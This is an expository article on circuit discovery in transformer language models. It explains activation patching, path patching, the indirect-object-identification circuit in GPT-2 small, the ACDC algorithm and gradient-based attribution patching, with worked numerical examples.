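# Circuit discovery in language models: exact patching, gradient approximations and attribution graphs

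## What a circuit is and what it means to find one

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Developers specify how a language model learns but not what it learns, so nobody knows in advance what each of its components does. A single behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, may depend on a small share of these components. Those components and the connections among them form a circuit. The idea began with image models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how Chris Olah and colleagues turned it into a research programme in 2020. Other researchers then applied it to language models.

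### The transformer as a graph

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for every token position. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), all of which read from the residual stream and add their outputs back into it. A head moves information between positions by computing a weight for every token so far and copying over a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for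 the next token.

Because components only ever add to the residual stream, its state after layer $L$ is a plain sum of the embedding $h_0$ and everything the layers have written since:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

An MLP in layer 9 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 2 as a separate term, even though six layers lie between them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as a set of "virtual weights" between any two layers: multiply the output weights of the earlier one by the input weights of the later one, and the product gives the strength of the direct link. (The model also rescales the stream before each read. They fold most of that step into the neighbouring weights.)

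In a transformer's graph, the nodes are the components, and every node has an edge to every later node. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in most of the early work, has 12 layers of 12 heads. With the 12 MLPs, the embedding and the logits, that makes 158 nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the number of edges as 32,491. There are so many because each head reads the residual stream separately for its query, key and value, and each reading counts as a separate input. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies.

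A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The researcher chooses how fine the graph should be. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treated each head at each token position as a separate node and left the MLPs out of the search. Others have used single neurons, or learned directions called features, as nodes.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

To look for a circuit, researchers first need a numerical measure of the behaviour they want to explain. Wang and colleagues used a task they named indirect object identification (IOI), now one of the field's most studied examples. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the prompt begins "When John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is "John", the name that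 has occurred only once.

The usual metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. A component that only makes it more likely that some name comes next raises both logits equally, so it doesn't change the difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference partly because it can expose components that work against the right answer.

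The prompt above is the clean input. It is paired with a corrupted input, which is as similar as possible but does not elicit the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues replace the second mention of the repeated name with a third name, so that Sally gives away the milk. John and Mary are then about equally likely, and the logit difference falls to near zero.

This choice matters because an experiment that compares the two prompts can detect only components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" paired with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing these prompts picks out components that identify the politician, but misses any that register that the answer must be a country, since those behave the same on both prompts. The table adapts their list of IOI corruptions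 to the prompt used here.

| Names in the prompt | What has changed | What the comparison can locate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John and Mary … Mary | Nothing (clean) | – |
| Alice and Mary … Mary | One name, same structure | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … John | Who gives and who receives | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| John and Mary … Sally | No name repeats | Whatever depends on a name being repeated |
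| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All the components relevant to the task |

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Two teams that corrupt the same sentence differently are looking for different circuits, and both may be right.

### The effect of one node

Activation patching measures how much a single node matters. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and stores the node's output, then runs the clean prompt and overwrites the node with the stored value when the computation reaches it. Everything downstream recomputes as usual. The effect of node $n$ on metric $M$ is

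$$\text{effect}(n) = M(\text{clean run with } n \text{ set to its corrupted value}) - M(\text{clean run})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives "John" a logit of 15.0 and "Mary" 11.5, a difference of 3.5, and that the corrupted run gives a difference of 0.1. Patching one head changes the logits to 14.2 and 12.2. The difference is now 2.0, so the head's effect is 2.0 − 3.5 = −1.5. The head was supporting the right answer, and replacing its clean output removes 1.5 of the 3.4 points that separate the two runs. If patching another head raises the difference to 4.1, its effect is +0.6, so that head normally lowers the logit of "John" relative to "Mary". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sign convention. Barez and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so helpful components have positive scores in their survey.

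To measure an edge's effect, researchers swap only the term that one later node receives, while every other node still gets the clean output. To measure effects on a task rather than a single prompt, they average over many prompt pairs. This takes a lot of compute because each node or edge needs its own run of the model, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

### Ways of removing a node

Ablation means overwriting a node so that it no longer contributes. The corrupted value is one possible replacement, and zero is the simplest. Zero is arbitrary, though, and later components may depend on a node's average output as a kind of constant offset, so zeroing it can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy.

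They used mean ablation instead, which replaces the node's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average removes what varies across those prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts matters. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name is repeated, which is much of what the circuit needs. They therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template, to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

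Corrupted-input ablation, also known as resample ablation, replaces the node's value with its value on the matched corrupted prompt, as in the worked example. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because the replacement is a value the node takes on some natural input. They cite an argument that zeros and means both push a model into states it would never otherwise reach. Hanna and colleagues also use corrupted values but suspect that mean values would give similar results.

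### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Testing a whole circuit reverses the logic of testing one node: keep the circuit and ablate everything else. In Hanna and colleagues' version, each node adds up its incoming edges as usual, except that edges outside the circuit deliver their corrupted values. With every edge in the circuit, this is just the clean run. With none, it is the corrupted run. Those two extremes supply a scale. If $b$ is the model's score on clean inputs, $b'$ its score on corrupted inputs and $m$ the circuit's score, then

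$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

With the invented numbers from before, a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 3.0 has a faithfulness of (3.0 − 0.1)/(3.5 − 0.1), or about 0.85, which is a common threshold. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also uses targets for a faithful circuit that start at 85%. The same formula applies under mean ablation, with $b'$ replaced by the model's score when every node is ablated.

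Faithfulness can exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out the head with the +0.6 effect might reach 4.0, for a faithfulness of about 1.15, and outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding every part that affects it in either direction. A circuit at 1.15 does very well by the first standard but is incomplete by the second, because it omits a head that affects the task. Researchers have continued to argue about such scores since.

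A circuit can also score high while missing half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which can produce the answer. One alone is perfectly faithful, even though the model uses both. Their completeness criterion catches the omission by requiring that, for every set of nodes $K$ inside circuit $C$, the score of $C$ without $K$ stay close to the score of the full model without $K$. If $K$ is the whole circuit that was found, the emptied circuit scores nothing, while the model can still produce the answer with the other sub-circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers check only a sample of them. Marks and colleagues use much less computation by ablating the circuit and computing the faithfulness of what remains, which should be near 0 if the circuit is complete.

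Minimality means that a circuit contains nothing superfluous. Some definitions require it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), for example, defines circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. Wang and colleagues' formal criterion requires each node to make a clear difference to the score once some suitable set of other nodes has been removed. The other nodes are removed first because a node in one of two parallel sub-circuits looks useless while the other sub-circuit is intact. However, Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, constructed circuits that pass all three formal tests yet contain smaller circuits that also pass them.

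### Three kinds of error

A proposed circuit can be wrong because of a bad measurement, a bad search or a bad substitute for the model, and these problems need very different fixes.

Measurement error is the gap between the estimated effect of an intervention and its true effect. The head in the worked example had a true effect of −1.5, so a shortcut that skips the patched run and estimates the effect as −0.9 has a measurement error of 0.6. Using a different corrupted prompt, or zeros instead of corrupted values, would also change the number, but this isn't measurement error because it changes the quantity being measured.

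Search error means choosing the wrong parts, and it can occur even when every measurement is exact. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Patching either one alone has an effect of 0 because the other still produces the answer. A search that keeps only nodes with a sizeable individual effect discards both, and the resulting circuit can no longer produce the answer. Hanna and colleagues make this point about their own reference method, activation patching. It scores edges without approximation, but because it scores each one independently, it may still produce a worse circuit than a procedure that accounts for the edges already removed.

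Removing parts one at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy network whose six nodes feed an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first node computes the correct answer by itself. The second and third cancel each other, as do the fourth and fifth, and the sixth is always 0. A search that starts with all six nodes and deletes one at a time can remove the sixth, but deleting any single member of a cancelling pair spoils the output, so the search stops with five nodes even though the first is enough. Finding the smaller circuit requires trying combinations of deletions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

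Replacement error can arise when researchers train a more readable stand-in for parts of the model and look for the circuit there. The stand-in may predict the same next token as the original model but compute it differently. In that case, even a circuit that was measured and searched for perfectly describes a computation the original model doesn't perform. Researchers can detect this mismatch only by intervening on the original model, not by further patching inside the stand-in.

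## Exact patching, by hand and then by algorithm, to 2023

Activation patching came to language models from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the effect of a treatment into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated single neurons and attention heads as intermediate variables, like the aspirin. They could run a model twice on the same sentence, whereas medical researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

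They studied gender bias. In their example, GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to its value on the "man" prompt. This indirect effect is the node effect defined earlier, measured as a ratio instead of a difference.

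In GPT-2 small, on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The heads also acted almost independently, as the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%. The important heads therefore looked easy to find, because when effects add up like this, scoring each head individually is nearly enough.

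In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the same idea to factual recall and called it causal tracing. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" through GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its value from the first run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points.

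Causal tracing puts clean values into a corrupted run, the reverse of patching as defined earlier. Both methods are exact, but they can give different answers about whether a node matters.

### From nodes to paths

Patching a node changes everything downstream of it. If a head in layer 5 has a large effect, it may write directly to the output, or it may feed a head in layer 8 that does. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. To measure how a sending head influences a receiver, such as the query input of a later head, they proceeded as follows:

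1. Run the clean and the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt again with all heads frozen at their clean values, except the sender, which gets its corrupted value. MLPs recompute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver would take in during this run.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

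Freezing the other heads blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect may include processing by MLPs.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to what came before. Written out in full, with a separate copy of the input for every path, it computes

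$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four copies receive the same prompt, this is equivalent to the original network. To test the claim that $f_1$ does not use $f_0$'s output, one feeds the corrupted prompt to $x_3$ alone and checks whether the network's output changes.

They tried this on induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, a previous-token head marks each token with the identity of the one before it. An induction head then attends to the position marked with the current token and copies the token there. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths that start from the same few tokens but run through other first-layer heads raised the figure to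 48.6%.

### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. For the prompt in which John and Mary go to the store and Mary gives away the milk, one can find the answer by listing the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left. They found 26 heads in seven classes that carry out roughly this procedure. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

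| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "Mary" as following "Mary" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "Mary", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "Mary", attend to the word after the first and give a similar signal |
| S-inhibition (S for subject, the repeated name) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "Mary" |
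| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "John" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone removes the name movers |

The search worked backwards from the output over many rounds. Wang and colleagues first patched the path from each of the 144 heads to the logits, averaging over more than 200 prompt pairs. Patching sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads, the name movers, and raised it for two, the negative name movers. This did not explain what the heads do. To check that the name movers copy names, the team computed what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

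Next they traced the name movers' queries, because the values seemed only to copy and the keys at "John" come too early in the sentence to contain much about the task. Another round of patching identified the four S-inhibition heads. To learn what those heads write, the team built six versions of the dataset that separately altered the identity of the repeated name and its position. Both signals mattered, but position mattered more. They used further rounds of patching to trace the values and keys of the S-inhibition heads and then the keys of the induction heads.

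Path patching measured effects, but at every stage a person had to choose the receiver, the input and the token position, and then work out what the newly found heads did. Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and they left the role of the MLPs to later work.

They found the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they had missed no copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Repeating the first round on the damaged model showed that other heads had taken over. They kept eight of these, using a cut-off they call arbitrary, and guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

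The finished circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "John" should cause more errors. On such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The circuit did less well on the completeness test. Removing random subsets of it revealed no problem, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and model's scores as much as 3.09 apart, on a task where the intact model scores 3.56. The full circuit's score was 0.46 from the model's, while a simpler circuit without the ten backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone would have given no reason to include those heads.

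Other teams did the same for new tasks. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Their metric was the total probability of end years above 32 minus the total probability of the rest. For the corrupted input, they changed the start year to 01. They traced the behaviour to four late MLPs, which raise the probability of later years, and a handful of attention heads that pass them the start year. This circuit kept 89.5% of the model's score. When they corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the score dropped from 81.7% to −36.6%, which means the model gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones.

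### ACDC, step by step

Conmy and colleagues saw a common routine in these studies. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decide how finely to divide the model, then patch repeatedly to strip away whatever doesn't matter. Their algorithm, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), automates the patching. It needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$, and works like this:

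1. Begin with a subgraph $H$ that contains every edge of the full model $G$. Order the nodes from output to input.
2. Take the next node and go through its incoming edges one by one, starting with those from the latest layers.
3. Take one edge out of $H$ provisionally. The receiving node now gets the corrupted value along that edge, and along every edge removed earlier.
4. Run the model and compare its predictions with those of the full model. If the mismatch has grown by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
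5. Continue until every node has had its turn. What remains of $H$ is the circuit.

The mismatch in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Over the tokens $t$ in the vocabulary it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) = \sum_t p_G(t) \log \frac{p_G(t)}{p_H(t)}$$

averaged over the prompts. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. An edge $e$ stays out if

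$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $\tau$ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.20. Removing one edge raises the divergence to 0.22, so the algorithm leaves that edge out and 0.22 becomes the new baseline. Removing the next edge raises it to 0.31, an increase of 0.09, so the algorithm restores that edge. Each decision therefore depends on the earlier ones. The threshold limits the increase from each removal but not the total, so a hundred removals that each add 0.02 would all pass and together add 2.0 to the divergence.

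Working backwards from the output saves effort, because a node's incoming edges can be removed once it has lost all its outgoing edges. At that point, nothing the node receives can reach the output.

### What the search costs

ACDC needs one evaluation, a run of the model over the set of prompts, for each edge it tests. For GPT-2 small, that means up to about 32,000 evaluations. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) writes the total computation as a preparation term plus one term for each edge examined. This total grows with the number of edges, which is roughly quadratic in the number of nodes at most, when every node feeds every later one.

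ACDC tests edges one at a time, so the number of tests does not grow exponentially with the number of edges. An exhaustive search would have to try every possible subgraph, and because each edge may be in or out, a graph with 32,000 edges has $2^{32{,}000}$ of them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes ACDC's one-by-one deletion as a way to avoid searching all of these, though one that may still be impractical for extremely large models. General path patching can also require exponentially many copies of the input, one for each path through a branching graph. ACDC avoids this by testing edges instead of paths.

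An ACDC run on the IOI task took 8 minutes on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, using a coarser graph that did not separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Adding processors gives only a limited speedup, because the algorithm has to decide whether to keep each edge before it can test the next. Later in 2023, a gradient method that scores all edges at once outperformed ACDC and used far less compute.

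### How much of the hand-found circuits it recovered

ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues encoded the hand-found circuit as 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them. This run used the difference in probability between valid and invalid years as its metric, not KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.01585.

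On IOI, a run with KL divergence kept nine heads, all of them among Wang and colleagues' 26 and together sufficient for the task. That test used 50 prompts built from one sentence template, whereas Wang and colleagues had used 15 templates. A third task was completing the documentation of Python functions, which Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak had traced by hand in a four-layer model without MLPs. ACDC found five of their heads, plus one that they had added later to improve their circuit's performance, and showed where that added head connects to the rest. It missed a supporting head at the main threshold but found it in larger circuits.

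ACDC's output depends heavily on a threshold, so a single run is weak evidence of how well it works. Conmy and colleagues therefore tested many thresholds and plotted the share of hand-found edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. They compared ACDC with two pruning methods that they adapted for the purpose.

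Subnetwork Probing, by Steven Cao, Victor Sanh and Alexander Rush, learns a mask with one number per component. In the adapted version, 1 gives the component its clean value, 0 its corrupted value, and anything between a mixture. Gradient descent adjusts the whole mask at once to keep the output close to the model's while a penalty pushes the numbers towards 0. At the end, each number is rounded to 0 or 1. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), by Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig, does no search at all. It gives each component $C$ the score

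$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \left(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)} \right|$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the clean and corrupted prompts and $F$ is the metric, and keeps the top $k$. Both methods choose nodes, so the comparison counts every edge between two chosen nodes as part of their circuit.

| Task | Objective | Replacement value | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
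| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docstring | KL | Corrupted | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-Than | KL | Corrupted | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| IOI | KL | Corrupted | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | Task metric | Corrupted | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| IOI | Task metric | Corrupted | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| IOI | KL | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Compiled model, proportions | Task metric | Corrupted | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
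| Compiled model, proportions | Task metric | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Compiled model, list reversal | Task metric | Corrupted | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| Compiled model, list reversal | Task metric | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence and corrupted values, ACDC leads on all three language tasks. The ranking varies across the other comparisons. These scores also measure agreement with the hand-found circuits, whose correctness later work has questioned.

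Conmy and colleagues ran one test that doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. They compared how closely circuits of a given size matched the predictions of a two-layer model with 305 edges on induction. ACDC did slightly better than the other methods for circuits with more than 20 edges. They then shuffled the model's weights, which destroys its ability to do induction, and ran the methods again. HISP and Subnetwork Probing with zero ablation still made some progress in matching the original model's predictions, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

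### Where ACDC fails

The compiled models ought to be the easy cases. Researchers produced them with Tracr, a program that translates a known algorithm into transformer weights, so the true circuit is certain. One model computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x", and the other reverses a list. Their circuits have 10 and 15 edges. ACDC recovers both perfectly, but only with zero ablation. With corrupted values it scores 0.679 on the first and 0.200 on the second, far worse than guessing. (Conmy and colleagues list the reversal task among ACDC's wins in the corrupted setting, but their own table gives HISP the higher score.)

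Patching from a corrupted prompt cannot detect components whose activations the corruption leaves unchanged. In these tests the corrupted prompts were other inputs of the same kind, so token positions stayed the same, and the researchers had to randomise the position embeddings to detect components that depend on position alone. Zero ablation does not solve this problem in general, since on IOI it lowers ACDC's score from 0.869 to 0.539.

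The choice of metric matters just as much. When the task's own metric replaces KL divergence, ACDC's score on Greater-Than falls from 0.853 to below chance. One reason is that a circuit can score higher than the full model on a metric like logit difference, so an algorithm that favors higher scores will discard any component that lowers the score. Some of the resulting IOI circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model on the same prompts.

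For this reason, ACDC found none of the negative name movers at any threshold when its metric was the logit difference. KL divergence penalises changes in either direction, and ACDC did find them with that metric, but only after Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.0575 to 0.00398. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, recovered the negative heads without any metric. They trained a small network to compress the heads' outputs into discrete codes and picked the heads whose codes appeared only on prompts that exhibit the behaviour.

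ACDC is still used despite this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) relies on it because, in models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a later gradient method kept 2–15%.

### Exact measurements, inexact search

Every measurement in ACDC is exact, but the search can still go wrong in the case raised earlier, where either of two heads is enough for the answer. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of the two heads, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and let the metric be

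$$M = \min(1, a + b)$$

On the clean prompt, $M$ is 1. Patching $a$ alone gives $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and so does patching $b$ alone. Patching both gives 0.

Scoring each head separately would discard both. ACDC keeps one, because it tests each edge in the graph left by earlier removals. If it tests $a$ first, $M$ stays at 1, so it removes $a$. Removing $b$ would then lower $M$ to 0, because $a$ is no longer there to compensate, so ACDC keeps $b$. If it tested $b$ first, it would keep $a$ instead. Either way, the circuit scores 1 but contains only half the mechanism.

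Causal tracing would have found both heads, since restoring either one to the corrupted run raises $M$ from 0 to 1. But it can miss heads that only have an effect together. If the metric were $\max(0, a + b - 1)$, restoring one head alone would leave it at 0, while removing one alone from the clean run would lower it from 1 to 0.

Conmy and colleagues built the first case into a one-layer transformer. Its two heads feed an MLP that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, which equals $\min(1, a + b)$ because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. ACDC kept one of the two heads, and Subnetwork Probing kept one along with several unnecessary nodes. HISP kept neither, because the function's gradient is zero around $a = b = 1$. Order also mattered in a model trained rather than built by hand, where ACDC did better on the induction task when it went through each layer's heads from lowest number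 to highest, the reverse of its usual order.

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are a natural, less symmetrical case. While the name movers are in place, a backup head adds little to the answer, so a search that removes one edge at a time will probably drop it. Conmy and colleagues report that the nine heads ACDC kept for IOI came from three of the seven classes, which did not include the backups. Lowering the threshold can't recover the lost head in the $\min(1, a + b)$ example, because the measured change is exactly zero. The backup heads do have small effects in the intact model, so a low enough threshold might keep them, along with every other edge whose effect is equally small.

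## The first gradient approximations, 2023

ACDC has to rerun the model for every edge it tests. Using gradients takes less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the metric changes as an internal value changes, and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives that rate for every internal value in the model. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda used these rates to estimate what activation patching would measure. He had worked on the idea in early 2022 at Anthropic, an AI company, and gives much of the credit to its interpretability team.

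### A straight-line estimate of patching

Take one node and let $M(z)$ be the metric on the clean prompt when that node outputs the vector $z$ and everything downstream recomputes. Activation patching measures $M(z_{\text{corr}}) - M(z_{\text{clean}})$. A Taylor expansion around the clean value splits this difference into a straight-line part and corrections for curvature:

$$M(z_{\text{corr}}) - M(z_{\text{clean}}) = (z_{\text{corr}} - z_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_z M(z_{\text{clean}}) + \text{terms of second order and higher}$$

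Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\text{effect}(n) \approx (z_{\text{corr}} - z_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_z M(z_{\text{clean}})$$

The estimate is exact if the metric changes linearly as the node's output moves from its clean to its corrupted value, and any curvature along that path introduces error.

Suppose a head writes a vector of three numbers (in GPT-2 small it would be 768). Its clean output is (2, 1, 0), its corrupted output is (0.5, 1, 1), and the gradient at the clean output is (0.8, 2.0, 0.3). The output changes by (−1.5, 0, 1), so the estimate is

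$$(-1.5)(0.8) + (0)(2.0) + (1)(0.3) = -0.9$$

The metric is most sensitive to the second number, but that number is the same on both prompts, so it adds nothing to the estimate. If this is the head from the first worked example, whose true effect was −1.5, the estimate has the right sign but is too small by 0.6.

Three passes through the model compute everything the formula needs for every node. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives each node's corrupted output, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives its clean output. A backward pass on the clean prompt then gives the gradients. It applies the chain rule layer by layer from the metric back towards the input, so it computes the gradient at every node along the way. Applying the formula to each node then takes one subtraction and one dot product.

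A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is roughly that of four forward passes. Nanda calculated that for GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation. He calls this comparison somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch only the important heads at individual positions.

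Nanda's own formula works in the opposite direction, patching clean values into the corrupted run and taking the gradient there. He notes that the method works in either direction, but the two directions measure different things, as they do in exact patching. Most later work on circuits takes the gradient at the clean run.

### Where the estimate holds

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of single heads, for their queries, keys and values, and for most whole layers. They were bad for the residual stream as a whole and for the first MLP.

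He blames normalisation for most of the trouble with the residual stream. The model rescales the stream to a fixed length before each layer reads it, so changing the stream's length but not its direction doesn't change the layer's input. The gradient therefore assigns zero effect to the part of a patch that points along the stream. This matters when a patch replaces the entire stream, but hardly matters for one head's small contribution, because most directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to the stream.

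The first MLP in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the embedding, which has only about 50,000 possible values, one for each token. The point halfway between two token embeddings does not correspond to a token, so there is little reason to expect the metric to change smoothly from one to the other. Nanda expected estimates at the embedding itself to be terrible for the same reason.

He presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses, with exact patching to check the top candidates afterwards. Overrated nodes will be found in that check, so it is worse to underrate an important node, which will then never be checked.

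### From nodes to edges

The same three passes can score edges. The input of a node $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so switching the edge from $u$ to $v$ to its corrupted value changes $v$'s input by exactly the change in $u$'s output. The estimated effect is that change times the gradient at $v$'s input:

$$\text{effect}(u \to v) \approx (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} M$$

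All edges into $v$ share one gradient, and all edges out of $u$ share one change in output. Suppose the head in the example feeds only the query of a later head and the logits, where the gradients are (0.4, 1.0, 0) and (0.4, 1.0, 0.3). The edge to the query scores −0.6 and the edge to the logits scores −0.3. These add up to the head's own score of −0.9, because the gradient at a node's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds.

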